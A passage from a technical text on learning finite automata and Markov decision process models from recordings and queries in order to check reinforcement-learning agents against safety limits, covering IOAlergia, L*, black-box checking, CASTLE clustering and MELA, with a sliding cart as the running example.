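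The sliding cart shows how this can produce a false pass. Suppose the recordings come from an agent that nearly always drives slowly. They contain 200 slow arrivals on the wet patch with 10 crashes, but only 10 fast arrivals with 3 crashes. The two crash rates differ by 0.25, which is below the limit of 0.53 for these counts, so IOAlergia merges the two nodes and gives them a single crash probability of 13/210, or 6.2%. The tester then uses the model to check a new agent that drives fast on dry floor and slowly on the wet patch. If the rest of the model is exact, the predicted risk is 1.5% per run, within the allowed 2%, but the true risk is 7.0%. A search for missing entries would not have found the error, because the recordings included both of the new agent's actions. About a hundred trial runs of the new agent would almost certainly have exposed it.

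If a state has no data for an action, the tester has to decide what to assume about that action. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, used two assumptions in their experiments with agents that crossed slippery grids with pits. They used the learned models to block risky actions. During training, they assumed that an unrecorded action left the agent's safety unchanged, because blocking every unrecorded action would have prevented exploration. For the final model, they proposed treating every such action as a safety violation.

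Testers who want to approve an agent should make the pessimistic assumption, since an unrecorded action then counts against the agent. But this protects them only from actions that are missing from a state. It does not help when the runs include just two tries of the action, both without a crash, or when the state's data for that action came from another node that was merged into it.

The better remedy is to explore while recording. Tappler and colleagues' agents took a random action in 40% of steps at first, falling to about 2% after 30,000 training runs. After every 1,000 runs, the researchers learned a new model from all the traces so far. The exploration gave good coverage early on. But if an early model wrongly marks an action as dangerous and the action is blocked during recording, later recordings contain no evidence to correct the mistake.

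Occasional exploration can take a long time to produce enough data. A cart that normally drives slowly but takes a random action in 10% of steps drives fast in only 5% of them, and a fast step on dry floor reaches the wet patch one time in five. It would need about 20,000 steps on dry floor to collect 200 fast arrivals, whereas a cart that always chose at random would need about 2,000. In longer tasks, however, purely random driving seldom reaches situations that take a series of good decisions to reach. A mixture of skilled runs, random deviations and, where possible, runs of the agent under test gives better coverage than any one alone. Random actions can cause real crashes, so the recording should take place in a simulator or on equipment that the tester is willing to damage.

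## Learning a model by querying the system

Logs often lack the actions that matter most in a safety check. Testers who can operate the system can fill these gaps with active learning, in which the algorithm chooses each experiment based on earlier results. Active learning requires a reset operation, which restores the system to its starting condition, and a step operation, which performs one chosen action and returns the resulting label. Both are usually easy to program in a simulator, but Muškardin notes that resetting a network device may require a complete reboot.

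### How L* builds its table

L* is easiest to follow on a machine without randomness. Suppose a cart's agent has a memory and drives fast until it receives three wet readings in a row, then drives slowly until the next dry reading. The testers don't know this rule and want to model the agent alone, as a Mealy machine with readings as inputs and speeds as outputs. A reset only clears the agent's memory.

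In an output query, the learner resets the agent, feeds it a sequence of readings and records the speeds. L* stores the results in an observation table. Each row represents a history (the readings so far), and each column represents a possible continuation. Each cell holds the speeds the agent chose during that continuation. If two histories have identical rows, L* treats them as the same state until it finds evidence that they differ.

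The table starts with rows for the empty history and its two extensions, "dry" and "wet", and with columns for "dry" and "wet". All six cells contain "fast", so the three rows are identical. In L*, such a table is closed, meaning that every extension has the same row as a history that already counts as a state, so every transition has a destination. The first hypothesis therefore has a single state, in which the agent always drives fast.

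A test with three wet readings then produces "fast, fast, slow", which contradicts the hypothesis. L* extracts the ending of this counterexample that reveals a missing state, "wet, wet", and adds it to the table as a column. This ending produces "fast, fast" after the empty history but "fast, slow" after one wet reading, so the table is no longer closed. L* makes "wet" the second state and adds its extensions to the table. One of these, the history "wet, wet", also has a new row and becomes the third state.

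| History | dry | wet | wet, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States** | | | |
| none | fast | fast | fast, fast |
| wet | fast | fast | fast, slow |
| wet, wet | fast | slow | slow, slow |
| **Extensions** | | | |
| dry | fast | fast | fast, fast |
| wet, dry | fast | fast | fast, fast |
| wet, wet, dry | fast | fast | fast, fast |
| wet, wet, wet | fast | slow | slow, slow |

Every extension now matches a state, so the table is closed again. For example, the row for "wet, wet, dry" equals the row for the empty history, so a dry reading takes the agent from the third state back to the first. The second hypothesis describes the agent exactly.

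Angluin's original algorithm also checks that the table is consistent, meaning that if two accepted histories have identical rows, extending both with the same input gives identical rows again. If it doesn't, the histories belong to different states, and L* adds a column that separates them. The version above, which processes counterexamples with a method by Rivest and Schapire, never accepts two histories with identical rows, so it can skip this check.

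### Testing whether the hypothesis is right

Only an outside test revealed that the first hypothesis was wrong. L* uses an equivalence query to find such errors. In *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, Frohme (2019) names conformance testing as one practical substitute for this query when the machine is a black box. The tester runs a set of input sequences on both the machine and the hypothesis and compares the outputs.

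The W-method, which Chow published in 1978, can prove that a hypothesis is correct if the tester knows the maximum number of states, m, that the real machine could have. For a hypothesis with n states, each test follows one of the hypothesis's transitions, tries up to m − n arbitrary inputs to reach states that the hypothesis lacks, and ends with a sequence that tells the hypothesis's states apart.

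For the three-state agent, the sequence "wet, wet" tells all the states apart. If m is 3, six tests prove the hypothesis correct, one for each transition. The method needs 12,282 tests if m is 13 and about 12.6 million if m is 23. Each additional possible state roughly doubles the number of tests because there are two inputs. With twelve inputs, each would multiply it by about twelve.

A value of m is also hard to justify. Muškardin points out that a system with a ten-state specification may not have ten states itself, because bugs often add states, as researchers found when they learned models of MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices. A value taken from the design documents may therefore exclude the faults the tester is looking for.

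The common alternative is to test with random words. The tester fixes the number of tests and draws their lengths and inputs at random. A random word of three readings has a one in eight chance of exposing the slow response above. If the agent changed its behaviour only after 20 wet readings in a row, a random word of 20 readings would have about a one in a million chance of detecting this. Random tests can support a statistical guarantee, but only for sequences drawn in the same way.

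A compromise called Random-W runs a fixed number of tests from every state of the hypothesis. Each test applies some random inputs, then a sequence that distinguishes states. It does not prove the hypothesis correct, but it reaches remote states that purely random input sequences rarely visit. Muškardin considers this kind of test the best practical way to gain confidence that few counterexamples remain.

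### Learning an MDP from repeated queries

A single answer gives little information about a system that behaves randomly, such as the cart on the wet floor. In *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues therefore store counts in the table. A cell might show that, after the history "D, slow, W", a slow step led to dry floor 190 times and to a crash 10 times.

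Two rows match if their histories end in the same label and no cell shows a statistically significant difference. The algorithm uses the same Hoeffding test as IOAlergia, but once both cells have enough observations, it also counts them as different if a label appears in one and never in the other. A single crash can then separate two histories. This makes the algorithm more sensitive to rare faults, but it also separates some histories that behave the same. If two histories each have a true crash rate of 1% and 100 visits, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them shows a crash. More sampling usually corrects the error, since both histories eventually show a crash.

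Matching is no longer unique either, because a history with little data may match several states. The algorithm assigns such a history to the matching state with the most observations. It estimates transition probabilities from that state's main history alone, whereas IOAlergia adds up the counts of everything it merges.

Each round of learning then has three kinds of experiment or check:

- The algorithm repeats histories for which it has too few observations. If the cart has rarely arrived on the wet patch at speed, these runs start with a fast step.
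- It looks for outcomes that the model rules out. It picks a state at random and steers the system towards it, with occasional random actions on the way.
- It compares the model's probabilities with the frequencies in all the traces collected so far.

If an action has still been observed too few times in some state, it leads to a state labelled "chaos" in the model. This is useful in safety work because it shows where the model lacks data. A tester can have the model checker compute the highest probability of reaching chaos, or can count chaos as a crash. In the published experiments, learning stopped once it had run for at least 500 rounds, chaos was unreachable, and at least 99% of the histories matched exactly one state. It could also stop at a limit on the number of rounds.

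Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues prove that the learned model converges to the true one as the number of samples grows, but they give no error bound for a finite sample. They compared the algorithm with IOAlergia on four systems whose true models they knew. IOAlergia learned from about the same amount of data, collected by choosing actions uniformly at random. The last three columns show the highest probability of the stated event under any choice of actions.

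| System and event | True states | Traces for L* | States learned: L* / IOAlergia | True value | L* | IOAlergia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid: robot reaches goal in 11 steps | 35 | 391,530 | 35 / 21 | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.231 |
| Large grid: robot reaches goal in 14 steps | 72 | 515,950 | 72 / 31 | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.021 |
| Slot machine: three bars | 109 | 7,542,332 | 109 / 97 | 0.364 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
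| Coin protocol: processes finish without agreeing | 272 | 98,064 | 163 / 94 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |

The advantage is largest on the grids. Their labels give only the type of terrain, such as sand or mud, so many positions look identical and the learner has to tell them apart by what happens later. IOAlergia merged too many of these positions. Its models were less accurate overall when it learned from the traces that L* had chosen, so the data alone do not explain the difference.

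The last row is the most worrying for a safety tester, because both models give a probability of zero to a failure whose true probability can be as high as 10.7%. The protocol is supposed to make two processes agree on the result of a coin toss, and it fails if it finishes without agreement. It takes at least 14 steps to finish, but the traces for L* contained five or six labels on average, so many of the later states never appeared in them. A tester should compare the length of the traces with the length of the task before trusting a result of zero.

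Learning accurate probabilities can require a lot of data, as the slot machine example shows. In an earlier run with a looser stopping rule, L* found all 109 states from 1.57 million traces, but its estimate of the maximum probability that the game was still going after a fixed number of steps was 0.301, compared with a true value of 0.25. With 7.54 million traces, the estimate was 0.261. Learning took about five hours, compared with under nine minutes for IOAlergia. If each trace took 20 milliseconds to collect, sampling alone would take 42 hours.

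With the larger data set, L* slightly overestimated six of the seven slot-machine probabilities and got the seventh exactly right. The overestimates probably arise because calculating the highest possible probability of an event favours actions that, by chance, led to it more often in the sample than they normally would. If the event is a crash, overestimating its probability errs on the side of caution.

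### The stochastic Mealy version

Muškardin adapted the algorithm to stochastic Mealy machines, so two histories can now share a state even if they end in different labels. If the cart's wheels squeal on half of its arrivals on dry floor, the MDP version has two dry states and needs about 400 arrivals to visit each one 200 times. The Mealy version needs only 200 arrivals because it has one dry state.

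The saving from using a Mealy machine depends on how often labels record something that doesn't affect the future. If every label corresponds to a difference in what happens next, the Mealy machine has no fewer states than the MDP.

### Searching for the worst case

A tester who cares about only one event, such as a crash, doesn't need an accurate model of everything else. Black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis introduced in 1999 for deterministic systems, uses the event to guide the learning. A model checker looks for a violation in the current hypothesis, and the tester tries it on the real system. One run is enough because the system is deterministic. If the violation occurs there too, the fault is real. If not, the tester uses the run as a counterexample to improve the model.

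For a probabilistic system, the model checker instead computes a strategy that chooses actions to make the event as likely as possible in the current model. Aichernig and Tappler's black-box reachability checking (2019) learns this model with IOAlergia. It then runs the strategy on the real system, mixing in some random actions, adds the new traces to the data and learns the model again. Tappler and colleagues use a similar loop for their control tasks.

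Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, use the MDP version of L* instead. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. L* produces a model from the data so far.
2. The model checker PRISM computes the strategy that makes the event most likely, and its predicted probability.
3. The program runs this strategy on the real system, 5,000 times in the main experiments. The strategy needs to know the current state, which the program cannot see, so it follows the observed labels through the learned model.
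4. A statistical test compares the observed frequency of the event with the prediction. If they differ, the program looks for the shortest recorded trace whose frequency contradicts the model and passes it to L*.
5. If the test finds no difference, or if no such trace turns up, the program tries random action sequences. When these reveal no difference either, it accepts the result.

The program also returns to the first step as soon as it sees an outcome that the model rules out.

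Shijubo and colleagues compared the two methods using Aichernig and Tappler's code and settings, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The table shows a selection of the results. The figures are average probabilities of the event on the real system under the best strategy found, estimated from 5,000 runs. The last column is for a version that skips steps 3 and 4 and uses only random sequences.

| System and event | Steps taken on the system | True maximum | Aichernig and Tappler | Shijubo and colleagues | Random sequences only |
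|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQTT message broker: crash within 16 steps | 3 million | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| TCP server: crash within 7 steps | 1.2 million | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.017 |
| Slot machine: three bars within 13 steps | 15 million | 0.499 | 0.482 | 0.492 | 0.005 |
| Same machine, only the reels showing a bar visible | 7 million | 0.499 | 0.427 | 0.495 | 0.424 |
| Large grid: goal within 12 steps | 1.5 million | 0.671 | 0.068 | 0.672 | 0.100 |

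On the two communication systems, where the event was an actual crash, the methods did equally well. On the grids, Aichernig and Tappler's method sometimes never reached the goal. Shijubo and colleagues attribute this to its greedy choice of runs, since it keeps following the best strategy found so far and may never discover a better one. This greedy choice also helped it improve faster at first on several benchmarks. On each of the 24 events tested, the newer method averaged at least 97.5% of the true maximum, while the older one fell short of that on about half.

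If the goal in the large grid had been a crash, a tester using the older method would have estimated the worst-case risk at 7% instead of 67%. A low estimate may only mean the search missed the dangerous strategy.

The last column shows how much running the computed strategy helps. Without these runs, the method found almost none of the TCP crashes, although the server crashes with 5% probability when it reaches the vulnerable point. Random actions rarely complete the steps that lead to that point.

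Computing time limits how large a system the method can handle. On randomly generated grids, it took around 3.5 hours to find a near-optimal strategy for 196 states, and the time grew with roughly the 3.4th power of the number of states. If that trend continued, 1,000 states would take about a month. Learning from recordings is more realistic for models as large as those of the control tasks, which have up to 1,122 states.

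Both methods evaluate the worst possible agent, which may be much worse than the one under test. If the worst strategy meets the limit, every agent does. For the cart, the worst strategy is to always drive fast, which leads to a crash in 6% of runs. This exceeds the 2% limit, but an agent that drives slowly may still meet it.

### Bounds without an automaton

A tester who only needs the maximum probability of an event does not have to learn a model. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gives a sampling algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower bound on this probability for every state and action. The algorithm starts with bounds of 1 and 0, tries the actions with the highest upper bounds, and narrows the bounds as results come in. It stops when the gap between the bounds is within a limit set by the tester, who also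 sets the acceptable chance that the bounds are wrong.

L* for MDPs offers no such guarantee after a finite number of samples, but the bounds require the tester to know a limit on the number of states and the smallest transition probability in the system. Without that probability, no number of samples could rule out a rarer path to a crash. The method also has to observe the actual state, so it doesn't suit a cart with a hidden slide. Brázdil and colleagues report experiments only for a related algorithm that has full knowledge of the MDP, so it is still unclear how many samples the guarantee takes in practice.

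### When querying is impossible or unsafe

Testers cannot choose the actions taken on a live power grid or in a fleet that customers are driving, so they have to work from logs.

A missing or unreliable reset is another obstacle. L* assumes that every query starts from the same condition. If a battery drains or a cache fills up over many queries, identical sequences give different answers for reasons that the model cannot represent. When learning an MDP, the algorithm may model this drift as randomness. Some algorithms need no resets, but Frohme notes that they often require a strongly connected system, in which every state can be reached from every other. A cart that cannot drive back to its starting point after a crash does not meet this requirement. Where resets work but are slow, as when a hardware simulator has to restart, an algorithm that uses fewer of them is preferable, even if its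 queries are longer.

Safety is the most serious limit, since these algorithms try actions that a sensible operator would avoid. A search for the worst case repeats the most dangerous strategy it can find. On the real cart, 5,000 runs of always driving fast would cause about 300 crashes, and the method may need several such rounds. If testers query a simulator or a digital twin instead, the model describes that substitute, so they still need ordinary traces from the real system to check that the two behave alike.

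## Turning continuous readings into a finite model

So far, the cart has observed only labels such as "dry" and "wet". A real cart would observe numbers, such as a wheel grip of 0.7134 and a speed of 1.382 metres per second. Before IOAlergia or L* can learn from these numbers, the tester needs an abstraction, a rule that gives every reading one of a finite set of labels. This rule limits what the model can show, because a safe level of grip and a dangerous one may get the same label.

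### Why raw readings defeat the learner

When sensors report several decimal places, almost every reading is unique, so IOAlergia finds no states with matching labels to merge and the tree of recordings never shrinks. Tappler and colleagues recorded 210,000 to 560,000 steps in each of four control tasks, and no reading occurred twice. A model learned directly from these recordings would have had one state for every step. Each state would have had one action with one outcome, so the model could have predicted only the recordings.

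Rounding works only when there are few sensor values. With ten intervals per value, two values give 100 possible labels, but the eight values of a simulated moon lander give 100 million. Most of these labels never occur, and most of the others occur too rarely for a statistical test.

### From readings to labels

CASTLE, the method that Tappler and colleagues developed for their control tasks, groups the readings that occur in recorded runs of a trained agent. The agent need not be very good, but some of its runs must succeed.

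CASTLE first reduces a long list of sensor values to the few features that best predict the agent's action, whereas principal component analysis, a standard technique, would keep the combinations of values that vary most. Tappler and colleagues assume that little of importance to the task is lost if these features predict the action as well as all the original values do. The automatic version uses linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the weighted sums of sensor values that best separate the situations in which the agent took different actions. In the semi-manual version, a person proposes features and trains small decision trees to check how well they predict the action. Tasks with few sensor values can skip this step.

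CASTLE then rescales the features so that each has the same spread. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, positions range from about −1 to 0.5, while speeds are only a few hundredths. Without rescaling, speed would barely affect the grouping.

The grouping uses k-means, which divides the readings into k clusters. The algorithm places k centres among the readings, assigns each reading to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its readings, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. Each reading's label is its cluster number. CASTLE adds "goal" or "bad" at the end of a run and replaces the first label with "start". With 16 clusters, a Mountain Car trace might begin "start, left, cluster 1, right, cluster 1" and end in cluster 15 with the goal label.

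The "start" label gives the model a single initial state even though the car starts in a random position. The "bad" label also covers runs that exceed the time limit, which is the only way to fail in Mountain Car. Position and speed don't show how much time is left, so a merged state can represent the deadline only as a chance of failing at each step.

IOAlergia learns the MDP from these traces. For Mountain Car with 16 clusters, Muškardin obtained models of 28 to 52 states. The models have more states than clusters because each cluster covers a range of positions and speeds, and the same action can take the car to different clusters depending on where in that range it starts. The labels therefore make the system look more random than it is, and IOAlergia adds states when the history helps predict where the car will go. These extra states can cancel out the benefit of the abstraction. In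 Muškardin's experiments with agents crossing grids, the models learned for the three smallest grids were slightly larger than the grids.

### Refining the model

CASTLE then improves the model with a loop like the one in Aichernig and Tappler's black-box reachability checking, except that the target event is reaching the goal. In each round, PRISM computes a strategy, and CASTLE runs it for 50 episodes and learns the model again. Tappler and colleagues used 25 rounds for three of the tasks and 15 for the fourth.

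The features and clusters do not change during refinement. Since k-means assigns every reading to its nearest centre, however far away that is, the model treats an unfamiliar situation as the most similar familiar one. This is a risk when a tester uses the model to check a new agent. A simple precaution is to give readings that are far from every centre their own label, such as "unfamiliar".

### Keeping track of the current state

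The program needs the model's current state to follow the strategy. The observed labels and actions should determine that state, but the learned model is incomplete, so the next reading may fall into a cluster that the model doesn't list as a possible outcome. A program that tracked only one state could not then determine the next one, even if the reading lay just across the border from an expected cluster.

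CASTLE therefore keeps a belief, which is a list of possible states with a probability for each. At every step, it does the following:

1. It adds up the probabilities of the states that recommend each action, and chooses an action at random in those proportions.
2. It takes the action, observes the new reading and measures the distance from this reading to every cluster centre.
3. It lists the states that the model allows after this action and weights each one by how close its cluster is to the reading.
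4. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the previous state, keeps the four most likely states and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the program is certain of the current state, and the model allows two next states, in clusters 7 and 9. The new reading falls into cluster 8, at a distance of 1 from the centre of cluster 7 and 2 from the centre of cluster 9. Its distances to all the centres have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. CASTLE fits a normal distribution to these distances and weights each possible next state by the share of the distribution above its cluster's distance. The weights are 0.98 and 0.84, so the new belief is 54% for the state in cluster 7 and 46% for the one in cluster 9. If the recommended action is "left" in the first state and "right" in the second, the program goes left 54% of the time.

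The update uses the model to determine which states are possible, but ignores the probabilities the model assigns to them. A state with a low probability in the model therefore still gets its full weight if the reading supports it.

### Results on four control tasks

Besides Mountain Car, the tasks were Acrobot, in which a motor at the joint of a two-part pendulum has to swing the tip up to a target height; Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags; and Cartpole, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for hand-made features and the second is for LDA. Mountain Car and Cartpole needed no reduction. All figures are averages over five repetitions.

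| Task and target | Sensor values | Recorded steps | Clusters | States | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, within 100 steps | 6 | 210,000 | 256 | 472 / 482 | 42% / 4% |
| Acrobot, within 130 steps | 6 | 210,000 | 256 | 472 / 482 | 82% / 35% |
| Lunar Lander, successful landing | 8 | 560,000 | 512 or 1,024 | 1,122 / 1,100 | 81% / 35% |
| Mountain Car, target unclear | 2 | 300,000 | 256 | 363 | 42% |
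| Cartpole, balance for 195 steps | 4 | 500,000 | 128 | 213 | 88% |

Tappler and colleagues give 512 clusters for Lunar Lander, while Muškardin's later thesis gives 1,024. Clusters in the thesis are numbered as high as 970, so at least the version described there must have had more than 512.

The 42% for Mountain Car is probably the share of runs that met a target equal to the trained agent's average number of steps. It cannot be the share that reached the top within the permitted 200 steps. The strategy took 136 steps on average, so if 58% of the runs had used all 200, the others would have had to average 48, less than half the 110 steps that the trained agent needed.

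The strategies performed well for such small models. On Lunar Lander, the strategy with hand-made features earned an average reward of 213, beating two of the three neural-network agents that Tappler and colleagues used for comparison. It needed only eight rounds of refinement to become effective. When the strategies failed to land, they usually hovered near the landing site instead of crashing. This may be because PRISM maximised the chance of landing eventually, with no preference for landing soon.

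The gap between hand-made and automatic features is large, and the number of actions may explain part of it. LDA can produce at most one feature fewer than there are actions. Acrobot has three actions, so LDA had to compress its six sensor values into at most two features. Lunar Lander has four actions, so LDA had to compress its eight sensor values into at most three.

The method needed a moderate amount of data. For Mountain Car, it used about 490,000 steps, including refinement, compared with a million to train the neural-network agent. The recordings came from that trained agent, so its training was also necessary, but this matters little to a tester, who already has an agent to check.

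### What a successful strategy shows

A strategy computed from a badly wrong model would rarely land a spacecraft. An 81% success rate is therefore good evidence that the model captures how the lander responds to its engines, at least on the way to the landing site.

It is much weaker evidence that the model's probabilities are accurate, as Hammar's network defenders showed. A strategy can succeed as long as the model ranks the actions correctly. A model that put the cart's crash risks on the wet patch at 0.5% and 3%, instead of 5% and 30%, would still lead to a strategy of driving slowly, but would badly underestimate the risk. Tappler and colleagues report how often their strategies succeeded, but not the success rates that the models predicted, so the results cannot show whether a model is accurate enough to check a 2% limit.

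Frequent feedback also hides prediction errors. The program corrects its belief with a new reading after every action, so a wrong prediction does harm for only a few steps. A model checker calculates the probability of a crash over a whole run without these corrections, so the errors can build up.

Finally, the refinement runs use strategies that aim for the goal, so they add little data about situations likely to lead to a crash, which matter most in a safety check. A tester could instead aim for the "bad" label, to search for the worst case, or for a particular cluster. In the 2024 version of their paper, Tappler and colleagues use strategies that aim for a particular cluster to compare how often two agents fail from it.

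### Choosing features and clusters

A feature can predict an agent's failures without predicting its actions. Suppose the recorded cart has worn tyres in some runs and a sensor measures the wear, but the agent never learned to use this value. CASTLE discards the wear because it doesn't help predict the agent's actions. The model then mixes runs with good and worn tyres, even though the cart crashes far more often with worn ones. Testers who propose features by hand can avoid this by checking that the features also predict crashes. Muškardin reports that the manual work took only a few hours for these tasks, mostly spent trying arithmetic combinations of the sensor values.

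To choose the number of clusters, k, Tappler and colleagues started with the elbow method, which increases k until further clusters hardly reduce the distances between readings and their centres. The method suggested about 128 clusters. More clusters gave better strategies but took longer to learn from, so they chose larger numbers for tasks with more sensor values.

More clusters also leave less data for each one. The Lunar Lander recordings contain about 500 steps for each of the model's 1,122 states, or 125 per action if the agent had used all four equally. A probability near 50% estimated from 125 tries has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Since a trained agent strongly prefers some actions, the estimates for the others are less precise. As with IOAlergia's parameter a, testers can compare models learned with several values of k.

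Hierarchical clustering doesn't require the tester to choose the number of clusters in advance. It starts with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, but the tester still has to decide at what distance to stop. *Learning from the Test* (2026) uses it to group whole runs that ended in failure. Three different stopping distances gave only three or four clusters for Mountain Car, but even the largest of the three left hundreds for Walker2D, a simulated walking robot.

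CASTLE also needs a finite set of actions, because it selects features by predicting which action the agent will take. It can't be applied directly to an agent that can turn a steering wheel to any angle. A tester could divide the angles into a few ranges, but the model would then treat all the angles in a range as the same action.

### Intervals that predict the outcome

Clustering groups numerically similar readings, but a small difference can separate safety from danger. In *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning*, Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026) set the boundaries between groups according to what the system does. Their method, MELA, is for systems that output their condition as one of a few states. One of their examples is a commercial intrusion detector whose output ranges from "safe" to "alert".

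MELA first selects the numerical inputs that are most informative about the output state. It then trains a decision tree on each input to predict the state and uses the tree's thresholds as interval boundaries. For the number of network connections, this gave three intervals: below 454, from 454 to just under 3,500, and 3,500 or more. An engineer can check these thresholds against experience much more easily than the centre of a cluster.

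The intervals may still be too wide. If two recordings have the same labels up to some point but then lead to different output states, MELA makes the tree deeper to get narrower intervals. If the contradiction remains at the maximum depth, it deletes recordings until the rest are consistent. In the experiments this removed only 0.1% of the recordings, but in a safety check the deleted recordings could be the ones that contain a rare fault.

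Ayoughi and colleagues compared their intervals with the same number of equal-width intervals on the intrusion detector and an aircraft autopilot. MELA's automata had 49.20% fewer states and transitions on average, and their accuracy on new recordings was 41.71% higher. The accuracy difference was statistically significant in nine of 15 comparisons. In one case, MELA's automaton had three states and the equal-width one had 290. The paper calls the equal-width intervals expertise-based, but the experts chose only the inputs. An expert who also set the boundaries might have done better.

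The choice of inputs can change whether an automaton satisfies a requirement. One requirement was that the detector should raise its warning level further during a heavy distributed attack. Two automata, each with one numerical input, satisfied it, while a third that used both inputs violated it. Ayoughi and colleagues point out that two of the three automata agree. However, the third can represent distinctions that the others cannot, so it would be better to investigate the disagreement than to accept the majority result.

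MELA is also too lenient about violations to be used for approving an agent. If the automaton violates a requirement but the recordings don't, MELA attributes the violation to merging and reports the requirement as satisfied, sometimes adding that the situation never arose. The violation may be an error in the model, but it may also be a real danger that the recordings missed, so the tester should try to reproduce it on the system.

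MELA's automata are deterministic, so they cannot express the cart's 2% limit. But a tester could use a decision tree to find the grip levels that best predict a crash within the next few steps, then give the resulting labels to IOAlergia.

### Systems that combine motion and sudden changes

In a hybrid system, quantities such as speed change continuously, but events such as a collision or a gear change can alter the behaviour abruptly. In *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems*, Aichernig, Bloem and colleagues (2019) studied a simulation of two model trucks, one following the other. They defined the labels by hand: six actions for the lead truck, such as braking hard for half a second, and seven ranges for the distance between the trucks, the shortest of which counted as a crash.

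Even with so few labels, active learning had not finished after about 260,000 tests and 2,841 crashes, by which point the deterministic automaton had 6,011 states. The distance range alone is a weak predictor of what happens next, because that also depends on both speeds. A deterministic automaton needs a separate state for every difference that affects later behavior.

Aichernig and colleagues therefore used the automaton only to find action sequences likely to end in a crash. They ran these on the simulator and trained a neural network on the results to predict the distance and speeds. When the network was trained on 200,000 random sequences, its predictions of whether a crash would occur were wrong in 7.23% of cases. The error was 5.22% with only 500 sequences aimed at crashes, and 2.55% with 5,000. The comparison somewhat favors the aimed sequences, because it leaves out the 260,000 tests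 used to build the automaton and the evaluation sequences were also aimed at crashes. Still, the experiment shows that an automaton too incomplete to support a verdict can help to collect data about rare failures.

Other methods keep the continuous quantities in the model. *Learning nonlinear hybrid automata from input–output time-series data* (Gurung, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) learns automata whose states contain equations of motion and whose transitions can make a quantity jump to a new value, as when a ball bounces and its velocity reverses. *CHyLL* (2025) uses neural networks and works without being given when or where the jumps occur. The jumps are the main difficulty, because a continuous network tends to smooth them out. Both approaches can describe motion more precisely than clusters do, but their models are harder to verify.

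### Neural encoders with error bounds

A neural network can also learn the abstraction and the model together. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) train an encoder that maps each reading to one of finitely many states, along with an MDP on those states and a simplified copy of the agent's policy. This method tended to assign every reading to the same state and needed elaborate training to prevent it. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) changed the training objective, which made the elaborate training unnecessary and sped up training by up to ten times.

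The attraction is a bound on the model's error, which neither CASTLE nor MELA provides. On average over the situations that the simplified policy meets, the behaviour of the real system and that of the model differ by at most

(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ).

L_R is the average error in the predicted reward, L_P is the average error in the predicted next state, and γ is the discount factor. Testers can estimate both errors from sampled runs with a chosen level of confidence.

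For long tasks, the bound requires a very accurate model. If rewards don't matter and γ is 0.99, an L_P of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.99, which is useless for a probability. Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires an L_P of about 0.0001. The bound also applies to discounted probabilities, in which later crashes count for less, whereas all crashes count equally towards the cart's 2% limit. IOAlergia can sometimes recover a hidden condition from the history, but the encoder cannot, because it uses only the current reading.

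The guarantee applies to the simplified policy, not the original agent. Delgrange and colleagues found that the simplified policy often performs as well as the original and sometimes better. But the two can still choose different actions in a dangerous situation, so developers would have to deploy the simplified policy to benefit from the guarantee.

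## Checking whether the model is accurate enough

If testers use a model to decide whether the cart meets its 2% limit, the model's crash risk for the wet patch must be nearly right. They can check the model's accuracy in four ways, from weakest to strongest: reading the model, using it to predict runs that were left out of the learning data, comparing its probabilities with measurements on the real system, and calculating an upper bound on its error.

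### Reading the model

Someone who knows the system can look through the model's states and transitions for anything impossible or missing. If a learned table gave slow driving on the wet patch a crash probability of zero, an engineer who had seen carts skid would question it. This check needs no further runs and can draw on knowledge that isn't in the recordings.

Showing the number of visits next to each probability helps the reader, because 0 crashes in 8 visits and 0 crashes in 8,000 both give an estimated probability of zero. When the states stand for continuous readings, the reader also needs to know which readings each state represents. If the states are clusters, the reader can look at each cluster's centre. The neural encoder of Delgrange and colleagues comes with a decoder that gives each state a typical reading and a spread around it.

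Nobody can tell by eye whether a crash risk should be 5% or 15%. Few people would read all 1,122 states of the moon lander's model, so it makes sense to start with the states one or two steps from a failure. A reader may also mistake a real fault for a learning error, so it is worth trying to reproduce a surprising transition before deleting it.

### Predicting held-out runs

Before learning, the tester sets aside perhaps a fifth of the recorded runs, keeping each run whole because steps from the same run are related. The tester then replays these runs through the finished model. If the model gives zero probability to a step that happened, it is wrong at that point. Otherwise, the usual score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each label that occurred, and lower scores are better.

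This average is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare failures. For a cart that always drives slowly, ten of every eleven steps start on dry floor, and the correct table scores 0.876. A model that gave a crash risk of 0.5% instead of 5% on the wet patch would score 0.882, so understating the risk tenfold changes the score by less than 1%. Testers should compare predicted and observed frequencies separately for each state and action, starting with those that can lead to a failure.

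Runs held out from the learning data have the same gaps as the runs used for learning, so it is better to check the model on fresh runs of the agent under test.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

A more demanding check is to compute the probability of an event from the model and compare it with how often the event happens when the agent runs on the real system. For example, the cart's table predicts that the mixed policy, which drives fast on dry floor and slowly on the wet patch, crashes in 1.2% of runs, or about six times in 500. If the wet patch were three times as dangerous as the table implies, there would be about 18 crashes.

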